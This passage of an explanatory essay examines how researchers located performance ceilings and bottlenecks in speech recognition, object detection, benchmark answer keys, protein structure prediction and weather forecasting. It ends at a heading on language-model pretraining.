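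Moore wrote that the field needed "a change in approach that would alter the slope"; he did not conclude that human-level recognition was out of reach. The estimate depends on b, which is a property of the recognisers that Lamel and her colleagues trained. Children showed that far less speech could be enough, although the comparison is imperfect because, as Moore noted, they hear speech together with everything else that is going on. His lines fall all the way to zero, so strictly speaking he had not found a method ceiling, but he had found that the method needed so much data that in 2003 it effectively had one.

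The straight lines could not have held indefinitely, because they eventually pass below zero, which no error rate can do. They also make no allowance for words that nobody could make out. Moore was extrapolating from 140 hours of audio to millions, and his own table showed that audio was not the only resource that mattered. With 135 hours of automatically transcribed audio, the error rate was 23.4% when the system's language model had learned from more than a billion words of text, and 37.4% when it had learned from only 1.8 million.

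### What deep networks changed

Between 2009 and 2012, groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the Gaussian mixtures with *deep neural networks*, meaning networks with several hidden layers. They kept the hidden Markov model. The network took several neighbouring slices of sound as input and estimated the probability of each state.

Hinton and colleagues explain why this helped. A Gaussian mixture can fit any distribution with enough bell curves, but it may need a huge number of them. For points near the surface of a sphere, a suitable model needs little more than a centre and a radius, whereas a mixture has to cover the surface with separate curves and needs examples for each one. They argue that speech has a similarly simple structure, since a speaker produces it by varying a small number of things, and that a network can exploit this. A network also shares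 what it learns between states. IBM's researchers had seen no benefit from more than about 10,000 states with Gaussian mixtures, but they settled on 32,000 with networks. They conjectured that the difference arose because each mixture needs its own data.

Networks with many layers were hard to train, so the groups worked in two stages. They first trained one layer at a time to model the structure of the sound, without state labels. They then used backpropagation to adjust the whole network to predict the states. The labels for this second stage came from an existing Gaussian-mixture system, which had matched each slice of the training recordings to a state.

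The best-known result came from Microsoft, where Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reduced the error rate on a set of telephone calls by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%, in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. Both rates are higher than IBM's 15.2% from 2004 because the test was different and the systems made a single pass without adapting to each speaker. Bourlard had expected new approaches to do worse at first, but this one did better immediately. However, it was a hybrid that kept most of the old system, and its single-layer predecessors had been little used for two decades.

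### Human error as a moving ceiling

As error rates fell, researchers began to treat human accuracy as the goal. For years they cited a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. Lippmann had published that figure, but his source was a "personal communication" without supporting data.

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the human error rate themselves in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Microsoft sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers added the test recordings without comment. One transcriber typed each recording and another corrected the result. The transcribers' error rate on Switchboard was 5.9%, and the Microsoft system's was 5.8%. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%. The differences were not statistically significant, so "parity" was a fair description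 of the result under those conditions.

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought 5.9% was high, so they repeated the measurement more carefully in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They used three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions of the official transcripts and had a senior colleague check their work. They reported the best transcriber's score.

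| Who transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| People, routine work (2016) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best of three people, before checking (2017) | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Same person, after checking (2017) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system made fewer errors on CallHome than Microsoft's, but it was 3.5 points behind IBM's human transcribers, while Microsoft's had been level with its own. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest that IBM's transcribers did better on CallHome partly because they could hear the whole conversation, whereas Microsoft's heard short segments. The two groups of transcribers differed in the information they had as well as in their effort.

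The measured human error rate can change a lot with care alone. On a related set of calls, transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when working very carefully and on 9.6% when working quickly. Stolcke and Droppo point out that using more transcribers, or letting them confer, would give still better results, and ask where to "draw the line on human effort". Microsoft later reported an error rate of 5.1%, according to *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and the Nonverbal Responses* (2019). That equalled the rate of IBM's best transcriber.

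Human accuracy was not a ceiling. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) rescored IBM's system after correcting errors in the official transcripts and changing some scoring rules. The system's error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. The two best commercial human transcription services tested had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%.

Some of the difficulty is in the recordings themselves. Stolcke and Droppo found that people and the machine tended to do badly on the same speakers, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard. Of the 40 speakers in that test, 36 also appear in the training data, which could have given the machine an advantage. The machine did worse on the four new speakers, with an error rate of 7.5% against 5.9% for the rest. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, also did worse on those four,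 at 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four were probably just hard to understand.

### Method, data and computing power

In 2015, Saon and colleagues predicted that machines would reach human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade, and that this would most likely take several orders of magnitude more training data as well as better networks. They had trained their system on 1,975 hours of speech. Microsoft's 2016 system used about 2,000 hours, and IBM's 2021 record came from the same standard collection, so even an error rate close to the old 4% estimate did not require the extra data. Other groups had collected nearly all of those recordings by the early 2000s, so the speech needed to reach 5.8% existed during the plateau.

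Xiong and colleagues trained one of their networks twice, on 300 hours of speech and on 2,000. They combined each version with an older language model based on counts of word sequences, and with a newer one that added neural networks. Comparing the results separates some of the causes of improvement. The figures are error rates on Switchboard.

| Training speech | Word-sequence counts | With neural language model |
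|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| 2,000 hours | 8.6% | 6.6% |

Training on nearly seven times as much speech lowered the error rate by 1.1 to 1.4 points, and the better language model lowered it by 2.0 to 2.3. Little of the second gain came from extra text, since adding web text to a neural language model in a related series of tests lowered the error rate by only 0.2 points. The design of the acoustic network also mattered. In early versions of the system, a plain deep network had an error rate of 13.4%, while more elaborate designs had rates of 10.3% to 11.1%. Combining several networks brought the final rate down to 5.8%. On this evidence, changes in method account for most of the improvement after 2011, and more speech accounts for a smaller part.

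Computing power is harder to separate from method because the new methods depended on it. Xiong and colleagues note that the basic designs of their networks had long been known. Training one on a single graphics processor would have taken weeks or months, and spreading the work over many processors reduced this to between one and three weeks. So there were probably two limits in the 2000s: Gaussian mixtures gained too little from more data, and the method that could replace them needed more computing power than researchers had.

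The large gain from language models supports Pierce's view that listeners rely on what they know about language. But his claim that speech recognition would remain very limited unless the machine understood what was being said was too strong. Microsoft's system matched professional transcribers even though its language model processed each utterance separately, without modeling what the conversation was about.

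Later developers used as much speech as Moore had forecast. According to AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a January 2025 press release, the default version of Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, was trained on more than 75 years of speech. That is about 660,000 hours, within Moore's lower range. A version trained on more than 500 years, or about 4.4 million hours, outperformed human listeners at recognising speech in noise. The match with Moore's figures is largely a coincidence, because he was forecasting near-perfect transcription of news broadcasts, whereas Whisper handles many languages and recording conditions. Extending his lines to 2,000 hours gives error rates of roughly 12% to 16% on broadcast news, and neural networks did far better than that on telephone conversations, which are harder. But his complaint about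 efficiency still applies. Eleanor Chodroff, one of the researchers behind the 2025 comparison, noted that people reach the same performance in "just a handful of years".

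## Object detection: an experiment that located the bottleneck

Moore relied on another group's published results to judge whether more data would end the plateau in speech recognition. Object detection researchers ran their own experiments on the same question in their field while scores were still nearly flat.

The standard test was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, an annual competition. A program received ordinary photographs and had to draw a box around every object from 20 classes, such as bus, cat, chair and person. A box was correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. A second box around the same object counted as an error.

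Detectors attach a confidence score to each box, and the metric, *average precision*, is higher when the correct boxes have the highest scores. Suppose the photographs contain four buses, and a detector's boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. It never finds the fourth bus. Precision is the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, so it is 1 when the detector finds the first and second buses and 0.75 when it finds the third. The missed bus counts as 0, which makes the average 2.75 / 4, or about 69%. PASCAL's formula differs in detail but follows the same idea, and *mean average precision* is the mean over all classes.

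In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote that performance on this test had "plateaued in the last few years". Most gains between 2010 and 2012 were small and came from combining existing systems or slightly varying successful ones.

### Templates over oriented gradients

Most leading detectors divided the image into small square cells and recorded how strongly the edges in each cell ran in each direction. They worked on these *histograms of oriented gradients* (HOG) instead of directly on the pixels. HOG keeps the rough shape of an object and discards its colour and fine detail.

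A *template* is a set of weights, one for each number in the histograms of a window of fixed size. The detector slides the window over the image at many scales and computes

score = w · φ(I) + b,

where φ(I) is the list of HOG numbers for the window, w is the template and b is a constant. Since a bus looks different from the front and from the side, a detector can use several templates and take the highest score. The popular *deformable part model* adds smaller templates for parts of the object, which can shift from their usual positions at a cost to the score. It reached 33.4% on the 2010 test. The best result before the plateau ended was 40.4%, from a system that added information about the rest of the scene.

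### Varying the data and the templates separately

The best PASCAL scores had risen since 2006, but the training sets had also grown, so it was unclear from the scores alone whether better models or more data was responsible. In *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the two. They increased the number of examples for 11 of the classes from 6,167 to 81,075, then varied the number of training examples and the number of templates independently. They also ran the experiment on faces.

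At first, more data often made the detectors worse. One cause was a setting that balances errors on the training examples against the size of the weights. Most software left it fixed, but the best value depends on the number of examples. Another cause was messy data. A template trained only on frontal faces beat one trained on faces from all angles, making 470 errors on the full training set compared with 900. The training procedure penalises an example more the further it falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so a few odd examples can spoil a template. Zhu and colleagues could have mistaken a bad setting for a limit of the data if they hadn't corrected for these problems.

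After the corrections, performance rose with more data and then levelled off at about 10 templates with about 100 positive examples each. The extended version, *Do We Need More Training Data?* (Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues, 2015), shows that the curves were not completely flat. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples, they rose in roughly straight lines, as Moore's curves had fallen. If the steepest line continued, the detector would need 10¹² motorbike examples to reach 95%.

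HOG itself might have been the limit, since a window with a bus and one without can have the same histograms. Nobody can calculate the resulting irreducible error directly, but the features must allow at least the best score that any detector has reached with them. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared their templates with part-based models that also used HOG.

| Detector, all on HOG features | Faces | Buses |
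|---|---|---|
| Separate whole-object templates | 76% | 56% |
| Shared parts, only arrangements seen in training | 78.5% | 64% |
| Deformable part model | 79% | 63% |
| Shared hand-labelled parts, only arrangements seen in training | 85% | not tested |
| Deformable part model, hand-labelled parts | 91% | not tested |

A part-based model did better with the same data and features, so neither could fully explain the plateau. Its advantage comes from how the parts combine. Adding up the part templates at one set of positions gives an ordinary whole-object template, so a model with P parts and L possible positions for each is equivalent to L^P templates, about 10²⁰ in these experiments. These templates share part weights, so they don't each need 100 examples, and many represent arrangements that never occurred in training. With hand-labelled parts, sharing weights raised the face score from 76%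 to 85%, and allowing new arrangements raised it to 91%.

The comparison on faces is somewhat uneven because the two best models learned from facial landmarks that people had marked in the training images, so their advantage came partly from better labels. The bus models had no such labels and still gained 7 or 8 points. At test time every model used only HOG features, so the 91% result shows that those features allowed far more than 76%.

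Part-based models levelled off too. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015) trained them on about 15 times as much data as PASCAL offered. With four components, each covering one view of the object, a car detector trained on all the data did only 1% better than one trained on a third of it. Larger models could still benefit from the extra data. Performance improved up to 16 components for cars and 10 for horses, then fell.

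### People as replacement parts

Devi Parikh and Larry Zitnick had looked for the bottleneck in another way, which they describe in *Human-Debugging of Machines*. They replaced one component's output with the answers of people who received the same input. If the whole system improved a lot, that component had been holding it back.

In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011), Parikh and Zitnick replaced components of a part-based person detector with human judgments, using 100 PASCAL photographs and 50 easier ones. To replace the part detector, they showed participants small, isolated patches of the photographs and asked whether each contained a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, another body part or no person. Ten participants judged each patch, and the machine used their answers to decide where whole people were. To replace the machine's model of how parts fit together, they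 showed participants coloured maps of the detected parts instead of the photograph. They also had participants draw the final boxes, replacing a machine step that only removed overlapping duplicates.

Part detection was the weakest component. On the PASCAL photographs, having people detect the parts raised average precision by up to 24 points. Human judgement in the last step, including the use of context, added as many as 15 points. People were not consistently better than the machine at judging how the parts fitted together.

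The experiment could not use people to replace feature extraction alone, because nobody can extract the features a human brain computes, and a person who recognises an arm uses human judgement as well as human features. But Parikh and Zitnick could restrict what people saw. Removing colour or lowering the resolution made little difference, while people did much worse when shown only edge gradients, especially on PASCAL. This suggested that gradients leave out useful information.

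*The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (Parikh and Zitnick, 2010) had already pointed to features as the bottleneck. People and ten standard learning algorithms classified images using the same extracted features. People saw the features as abstract coloured grids, so they could not use their knowledge of what objects look like. They did worse than the best algorithms, and seeing more than about 16 examples per class did not help them. On almost every dataset in the machine experiments, the choice of features affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm or the amount of data did.

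The result for people is weak evidence about human learning because reading coloured grids is an unnatural task. On one task, changing the display style raised people's accuracy from 34% to 50%. The feature comparison is more reliable, but it covered only features that already existed.

### Features learned from another task

R-CNN, the system that ended the plateau, replaced HOG with features learned by a convolutional neural network. Such a network applies the same small detectors all over an image and builds later detectors on the outputs of earlier ones. An existing program first proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to a fixed size, passes it through the network to get 4,096 numbers, and scores those numbers with a simple template for each class.

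PASCAL had too few labelled boxes to train such a large network, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it to classify whole images, using 1.2 million labelled examples from ImageNet. They then continued training it on PASCAL. R-CNN scored 53.3% on the 2012 test, a relative improvement of more than 30% on the previous best result.

The closest comparison to R-CNN is an older system that used the same region proposals but had hand-designed features and a more complicated classifier. On the 2010 test, the older system scored 35.1% and R-CNN scored 50.2%, or 53.7% with a final step that adjusts the boxes. On the 2007 test, R-CNN scored 46.2% with features learned from ImageNet alone, well above the part model's 33.7%. Further training on PASCAL raised R-CNN's score to 54.2%.

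The gain was very uneven across classes:

| Class (2007 test) | Deformable part model | R-CNN, boxes not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12.7% | 56.1% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 60.7% |
| Person | 43.2% | 54.2% |
| Bus | 54.3% | 62.6% |
| Horse | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Mean of all 20 | 33.7% | 54.2% |

HOG templates were already fairly good at detecting buses and horses, but very poor at detecting cats and dogs, which curl up and stretch out. The gain on dogs may also be partly due to ImageNet, whose classes include many dog breeds.

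### How good was the forecast?

In 2012, Zhu and colleagues concluded that simply enlarging the training sets would bring little benefit. They thought there might be significant room to improve representations and learning algorithms, "even when restricted to existing feature descriptors". In the 2015 version, they conjectured more broadly that the greatest gains would keep coming from representations and algorithms that use large datasets efficiently.

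Zhu and colleagues were right that more examples for the same templates would not end the plateau. R-CNN also fits their broader conjecture well, since it made efficient use of a large dataset, but it had already appeared by 2015. They were right in 2012 that HOG had room left, yet the largest gain came from abandoning it. Even in 2015, they argued that the strategic issues were how models share and recombine parts, rather than the features, but R-CNN had no explicit model of parts. Part models and learned features were still compatible. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) describes a part model that uses learned features in place of HOG.

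Carl Vondrick, who worked on both versions, also helped turn HOG features back into images in *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). A detector had reported a car in a patch of sea water, and the patch does look like a car in the reconstructed image. Other confident false alarms also looked like the objects the detector had reported, so the researchers judged that more data or a better learning algorithm was unlikely to correct them. This is consistent with the results on faces and buses. HOG contained more information than whole-object templates could use, but too little for some decisions.

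None of the experiments could have predicted the size of the gain from learned features. Parikh and Zitnick had shown that much better recognition of small patches was possible, because people could do it, but not how to build a machine that could. They had also tested improvements only within the existing sequence of steps. People who searched the whole photograph themselves did better than any combination of human and machine components, which suggested that the sequence itself might be a limit.

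The available evidence on learned features would have suggested a modest gain. Two earlier attempts to add them to part models had improved scores by 2.5 and 4 points over their baselines. According to *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues, 2014), vision researchers before 2012 knew neural networks mainly for overfitting and would have thought it unreasonable to expect them to learn features that transfer to other tasks. Azizpour and colleagues used features from networks trained on ImageNet to beat every published method that didn't use such networks on 16 of 17 standard datasets.

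### More data for the new method

In *Fast R-CNN*, Girshick (2015) tested whether more training data would improve a faster successor to R-CNN. Roughly tripling the training set, to 16,500 images, raised its score on the 2007 test from 66.9% to 70.0%. On the 2012 test, nearly doubling the training set, to 21,500 images, raised the score from 65.7% to 68.4%. The runs with more data also trained for longer, which may account for part of the gains.

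The last tripling of data in Modolo and colleagues' car experiment had brought a gain of only about 1%, although they started from far more examples per class. So learned features had made additional data useful again, at least at this scale. But changing the method still brought a larger gain. When Girshick and colleagues gave the original R-CNN a deeper network, with no extra PASCAL images, its score on the 2007 test rose from 58.5% to 66.0%.

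## Limits that held: wrong answer keys, experimental error and chaotic weather

The object-detection researchers could not calculate how much error their image features made unavoidable. Other researchers have found ways to measure such limits for test answer keys, protein structures and weather forecasts, and those limits have mostly held.

### How many answer keys are wrong

Researchers commonly test image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs with one label each. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an audit of these labels. A program flagged doubtful ones, and people who inspected the flagged images confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the set. The true figure is probably higher, because people didn't inspect the other images.

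Other audits found more errors. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes one in which researchers worked with ecologists on 13,450 of the photographs, mostly of wild animals. They put the error rate at 12%, and in some classes more than 90% of the labels were wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate of about 20% and describes identical photographs that carry different labels. A classifier that gives the same answer to the same picture cannot match all of those labels. The estimates vary partly because many photographs show several objects, and auditors have to decide whether a label for only one of them is a mistake.

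MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), experts rechecked 5,700 of its questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains errors. Their audit seems reliable, at least in mathematics. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a separate relabelling that covered 100 of the same school mathematics questions. The two agreed on 99, and on the other an MMLU auditor had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

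Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions and 60 of its keys are wrong. A perfect model scores 94%, because on those 60 questions it picks the right answer and loses the mark. In general,

score = 0.94·a + 0.06·m,

where a is the share of correctly keyed questions the model gets right and m is the share of wrong keys it matches. A model that scores 96% must have an m of at least one third, even if a is 1. In other words, it gave the same wrong answer as the key on at least 20 of the 60 faulty questions.

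Better knowledge of the subject cannot produce such a score. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may have learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. Large image classifiers tend to reproduce systematic labelling errors in this second way. The 6% may also be too high, because if auditors checked a random sample of 500 questions, their estimate has a margin of about two percentage points either way. And if the 60 questions each have two defensible answers, a perfect model might match half of those keys and score 97%.

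### Expert tests with faulty answers

Error rates are higher on tests that only specialists can write. Humanity's Last Exam, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a collection of very hard academic questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised edition, cites a 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers. The 99 were not a random sample, because the researchers kept only text questions that had exact answers and required several steps of reasoning.

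Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, most of them at Yale, audit six physics tests. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. That is about 96 correct answers before and 91 after, so the score rose only because the set shrank. The auditors looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt, so any wrong answer key it had matched stayed in. The audit is good evidence that many of the recorded failures were not the model's fault, but it does not give an error rate for the exam.

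Sometimes the grading software was at fault. On one question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6·P/18. These are the same quantity, but the software gave the answer no marks. In the three tests drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the model for only 4 of the 152 failures they examined.

Even careful experts make mistakes that a strong model can expose. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. The physicists who contributed those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each time the corrected answer matched Astra's. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The answers were numbers that are hard to guess,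 so the agreement is strong evidence that Astra was right. If the physicists had trusted their first solutions, they would have recorded a ceiling several points too low and attributed it to the model.

### Protein structures and the limits of experiment

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that the order of the amino acids fully specifies this shape. Yet for half a century, nobody could reliably predict the shape from the order. Since 1994, researchers have measured progress with a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still determining or have recently determined but not released. They typically have three weeks to respond, according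 to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

The main score, GDT_TS, compares a predicted structure with the experimental one. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, assessors calculate the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its experimental position, then average the four percentages.

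From the mid-1990s to 2016, protein structure prediction improved slowly and remained inaccurate for difficult proteins, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. Scores jumped in 2018 and again in 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged a score of 88 on 96 targets. The slow progress had reflected the limits of the older methods, though the data had changed too. AlphaFold 2 used a new kind of neural network, but it also drew on huge databases of genetic sequences and a growing number of known structures. Related sequences help because amino acids that evolve together are often close together in the folded protein.

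John Moult, one of CASP's founders, informally treated a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment. A prediction with every atom within 2 ångströms and 60% of them within 1 scores exactly 90, so its missing ten points all come from atoms that are off by 1 to 2 ångströms. A better predictor could not reliably gain those points, because two laboratories that determine the same structure can differ by that much in places. These differences arise because loops move, crystals squeeze molecules and measurements have errors.

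Scores since then fit this explanation. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the best predictions for single proteins improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had been released by then. But scores would also have levelled off if the prediction methods had stalled for some other reason.

Better evidence comes from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) experiments, which give information about the positions of atoms in solution. Researchers can compare both the predicted and the experimental structure with the raw data, without assuming that the experimental structure is right. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes the results for three CASP targets from 2020. AlphaFold 2's prediction fitted the data worse than the experimental structure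 for one target, a protein that moves a great deal, and as well or better for the other two. For one of those two, researchers used the prediction to reanalyse the data and produced a revised experimental structure that did better on other quality checks. Part of the prediction's apparent error came from the original experimental structure, just as part of the apparent error in the physics problems came from the answer key.

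Some of the remaining error cannot be eliminated using the sequence alone. In 2024 the organisers split a few proteins into separately scored pieces, and an assessor judged that nearly all the joints between pieces were probably flexible. The arrangement of the pieces may depend on the protein's surroundings, which a sequence does not describe.

### Why weather forecasts run out

The weather limit began as an argument about physics. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in plain terms in a conference paper, *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975):

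1. Observations can never capture every gust and cloud.
2. Errors in these small features reach full size within a fraction of a day.
3. Small features push on larger ones, so after a day or so the large-scale forecast is wrong by about one degree and one metre per second.
4. Those errors double about every three days until the forecast is no better than a realistic weather map picked at random.

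Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasts had "an absolute limit of a few weeks".

Sensitivity to small errors does not by itself set a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. If errors always doubled every three days, observations eight times as accurate would add nine days to the forecast, and the next eightfold improvement would add nine more. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, errors in smaller features grow faster, which would set such a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error needs 8 days to spread from storms to the global pattern, 4 days to reach storms from features half their size, 2 days to reach those from features half as big again, and so on. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 days, however small the first error. Each improvement in the observations adds half as much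 time as the last. *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" to mean this absolute limit, not ordinary chaos.

Whether the atmosphere behaves this way depends on how much of its energy is in small motions. In theory, the barrier disappears if the energy falls off steeply enough towards smaller scales.

### Measuring the limit with paired simulations

Meteorologists measure the limit by running a weather model twice from almost identical starting states and watching the runs drift apart. Once the runs differ as much as the weather on two randomly chosen days, the forecast is worthless. The method assumes that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere, but it needs no comparison with actual weather, so it does not depend on how good current forecasts are.

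*Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) used forecasts that the European weather centre had already made for each day at several ranges. Lorenz paired forecasts for the same day, such as yesterday's forecast for tomorrow and today's forecast for tomorrow, and calculated that small differences between them double in about 2.4 days. The errors in real forecasts grew faster than these differences, so there was room for a better model. Lorenz judged that forecasts ten days ahead could become at least as good as those then made for seven. Over roughly the next three decades, the range of useful forecasts grew from about seven days to about ten.

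In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues repeated the measurement with the same centre's far more detailed model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 kilometres across. They ran ten forecasts from each of six dates, with starting states that differed by as much as the uncertainty left by today's observations. They then ran ten more from each date with a tenth of that uncertainty.

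| | Today's uncertainty | One tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs differ as much as random days | 10–12 days | 14–15 days |
| Forecasts stop being useful | about 10 days | 13–15 days |

The tenfold cut gained about four days. At a constant doubling time of 2.4 days it would have gained eight, so the smallest errors did grow faster, as Lorenz had argued. Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth with

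dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, α is the growth rate of large-scale errors and β is the error that small-scale features keep adding. Because of β, the error grows even from zero. According to the fitted curve, cutting the starting error to one ten-billionth would gain almost nothing beyond the tenfold cut.

A single pair of runs in an American model with 3-kilometre cells gave similar growth, but the result still covers only two models and two seasons. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method, partly because models have errors of their own. Sun (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that model error is irrelevant to a limit that would apply even to a perfect model. That is true of the limit as defined, but anyone measuring it has to use an imperfect model. Zhang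 and colleagues accepted that better models could change the estimate, and thought it more likely to fall than to rise. Zoltan Toth gave a much longer figure, telling Physics World that skilful forecasts might reach 129 days at most. He based this outer bound on how long the atmosphere takes to replace all its energy.

### Machine-learned models and the two-week limit

Weather models that learn from about 40 years of past weather, instead of solving physical equations, have reopened the question. They run quickly, and researchers can use backpropagation to trace a forecast's error back to the starting values. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, did this with Google DeepMind's GraphCast. They ran a forecast for a past date, compared it with the weather that followed, nudged the starting values to reduce the error, and repeated this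 many times.

Adjusting the starting state cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86% over 732 starting times in 2020. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least this long, and that small-scale errors may affect them only weakly. They do not claim that anyone could find the right starting state in advance.

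The method uses the weather that later occurred to choose each forecast's starting conditions, and it can adjust roughly ten million numbers. Adding only the average adjustment to every start, which requires much less hindsight, reduced the error by just 1–2%. Forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather lost their advantage near day 30, about 16 days after the fit ended. An ordinary forecast begun on day 14 from an excellent estimate of the weather would be expected to last roughly as long.

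Some of the gain also came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another learned model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so the test somewhat understates how much the adjustments improved the starting state, but Vonich and Hakim accept that they correct errors in both the starting state and GraphCast.

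A deeper objection is that these models lack the process that is supposed to cause the limit. Tiny errors grow explosively in the first day or two in physics-based models, but not in GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) found the same weakness in four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts.

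In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no explosive growth of small errors. Networks trained on everything reproduced that growth, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, small errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, although this version also has to run 24 times as often, so its own errors have more chances to build up.

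Leaving out small motions therefore seems to make a model better at forecasting but unsuitable for testing whether those motions limit forecasts. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not treat the physics-based models as conclusive, and they call for predictability theory to be re-examined. Vonich and Hakim also have some support from earlier work by Durran and Gingrich (2014), who suggested that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit regional forecasts more than small-scale errors do. For now, two weeks remains the best-supported estimate of the limit for forecasts made from observations, but the explanation for it is less certain than it was.

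### Comparing results that should agree

Each of these ceilings came from comparing results that would agree if there were no noise: two sets of answers to the same questions, two structures for the same protein, or two simulations of the same weather. None of the estimates used the best system's score. Researchers had measured human transcription error in much the same way. The comparison can still mislead if both results share a mistake, and this risk is greatest for the weather estimate because both simulations come from one model.

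The ceilings also depend on what the predictor receives and what counts as correct. Correcting the answer keys would raise the 94% ceiling in the worked example to 100%. A protein predictor given the conditions in the crystal might match the laboratory's structure more closely. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere would add about two days to useful forecasts. The two-week limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Lorenz thought that averages over longer periods might be predictable much further ahead, because sea temperatures change slowly and influence the weather above them.

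## The claim that language-model pretraining had hit a wall, 2024 to 2026

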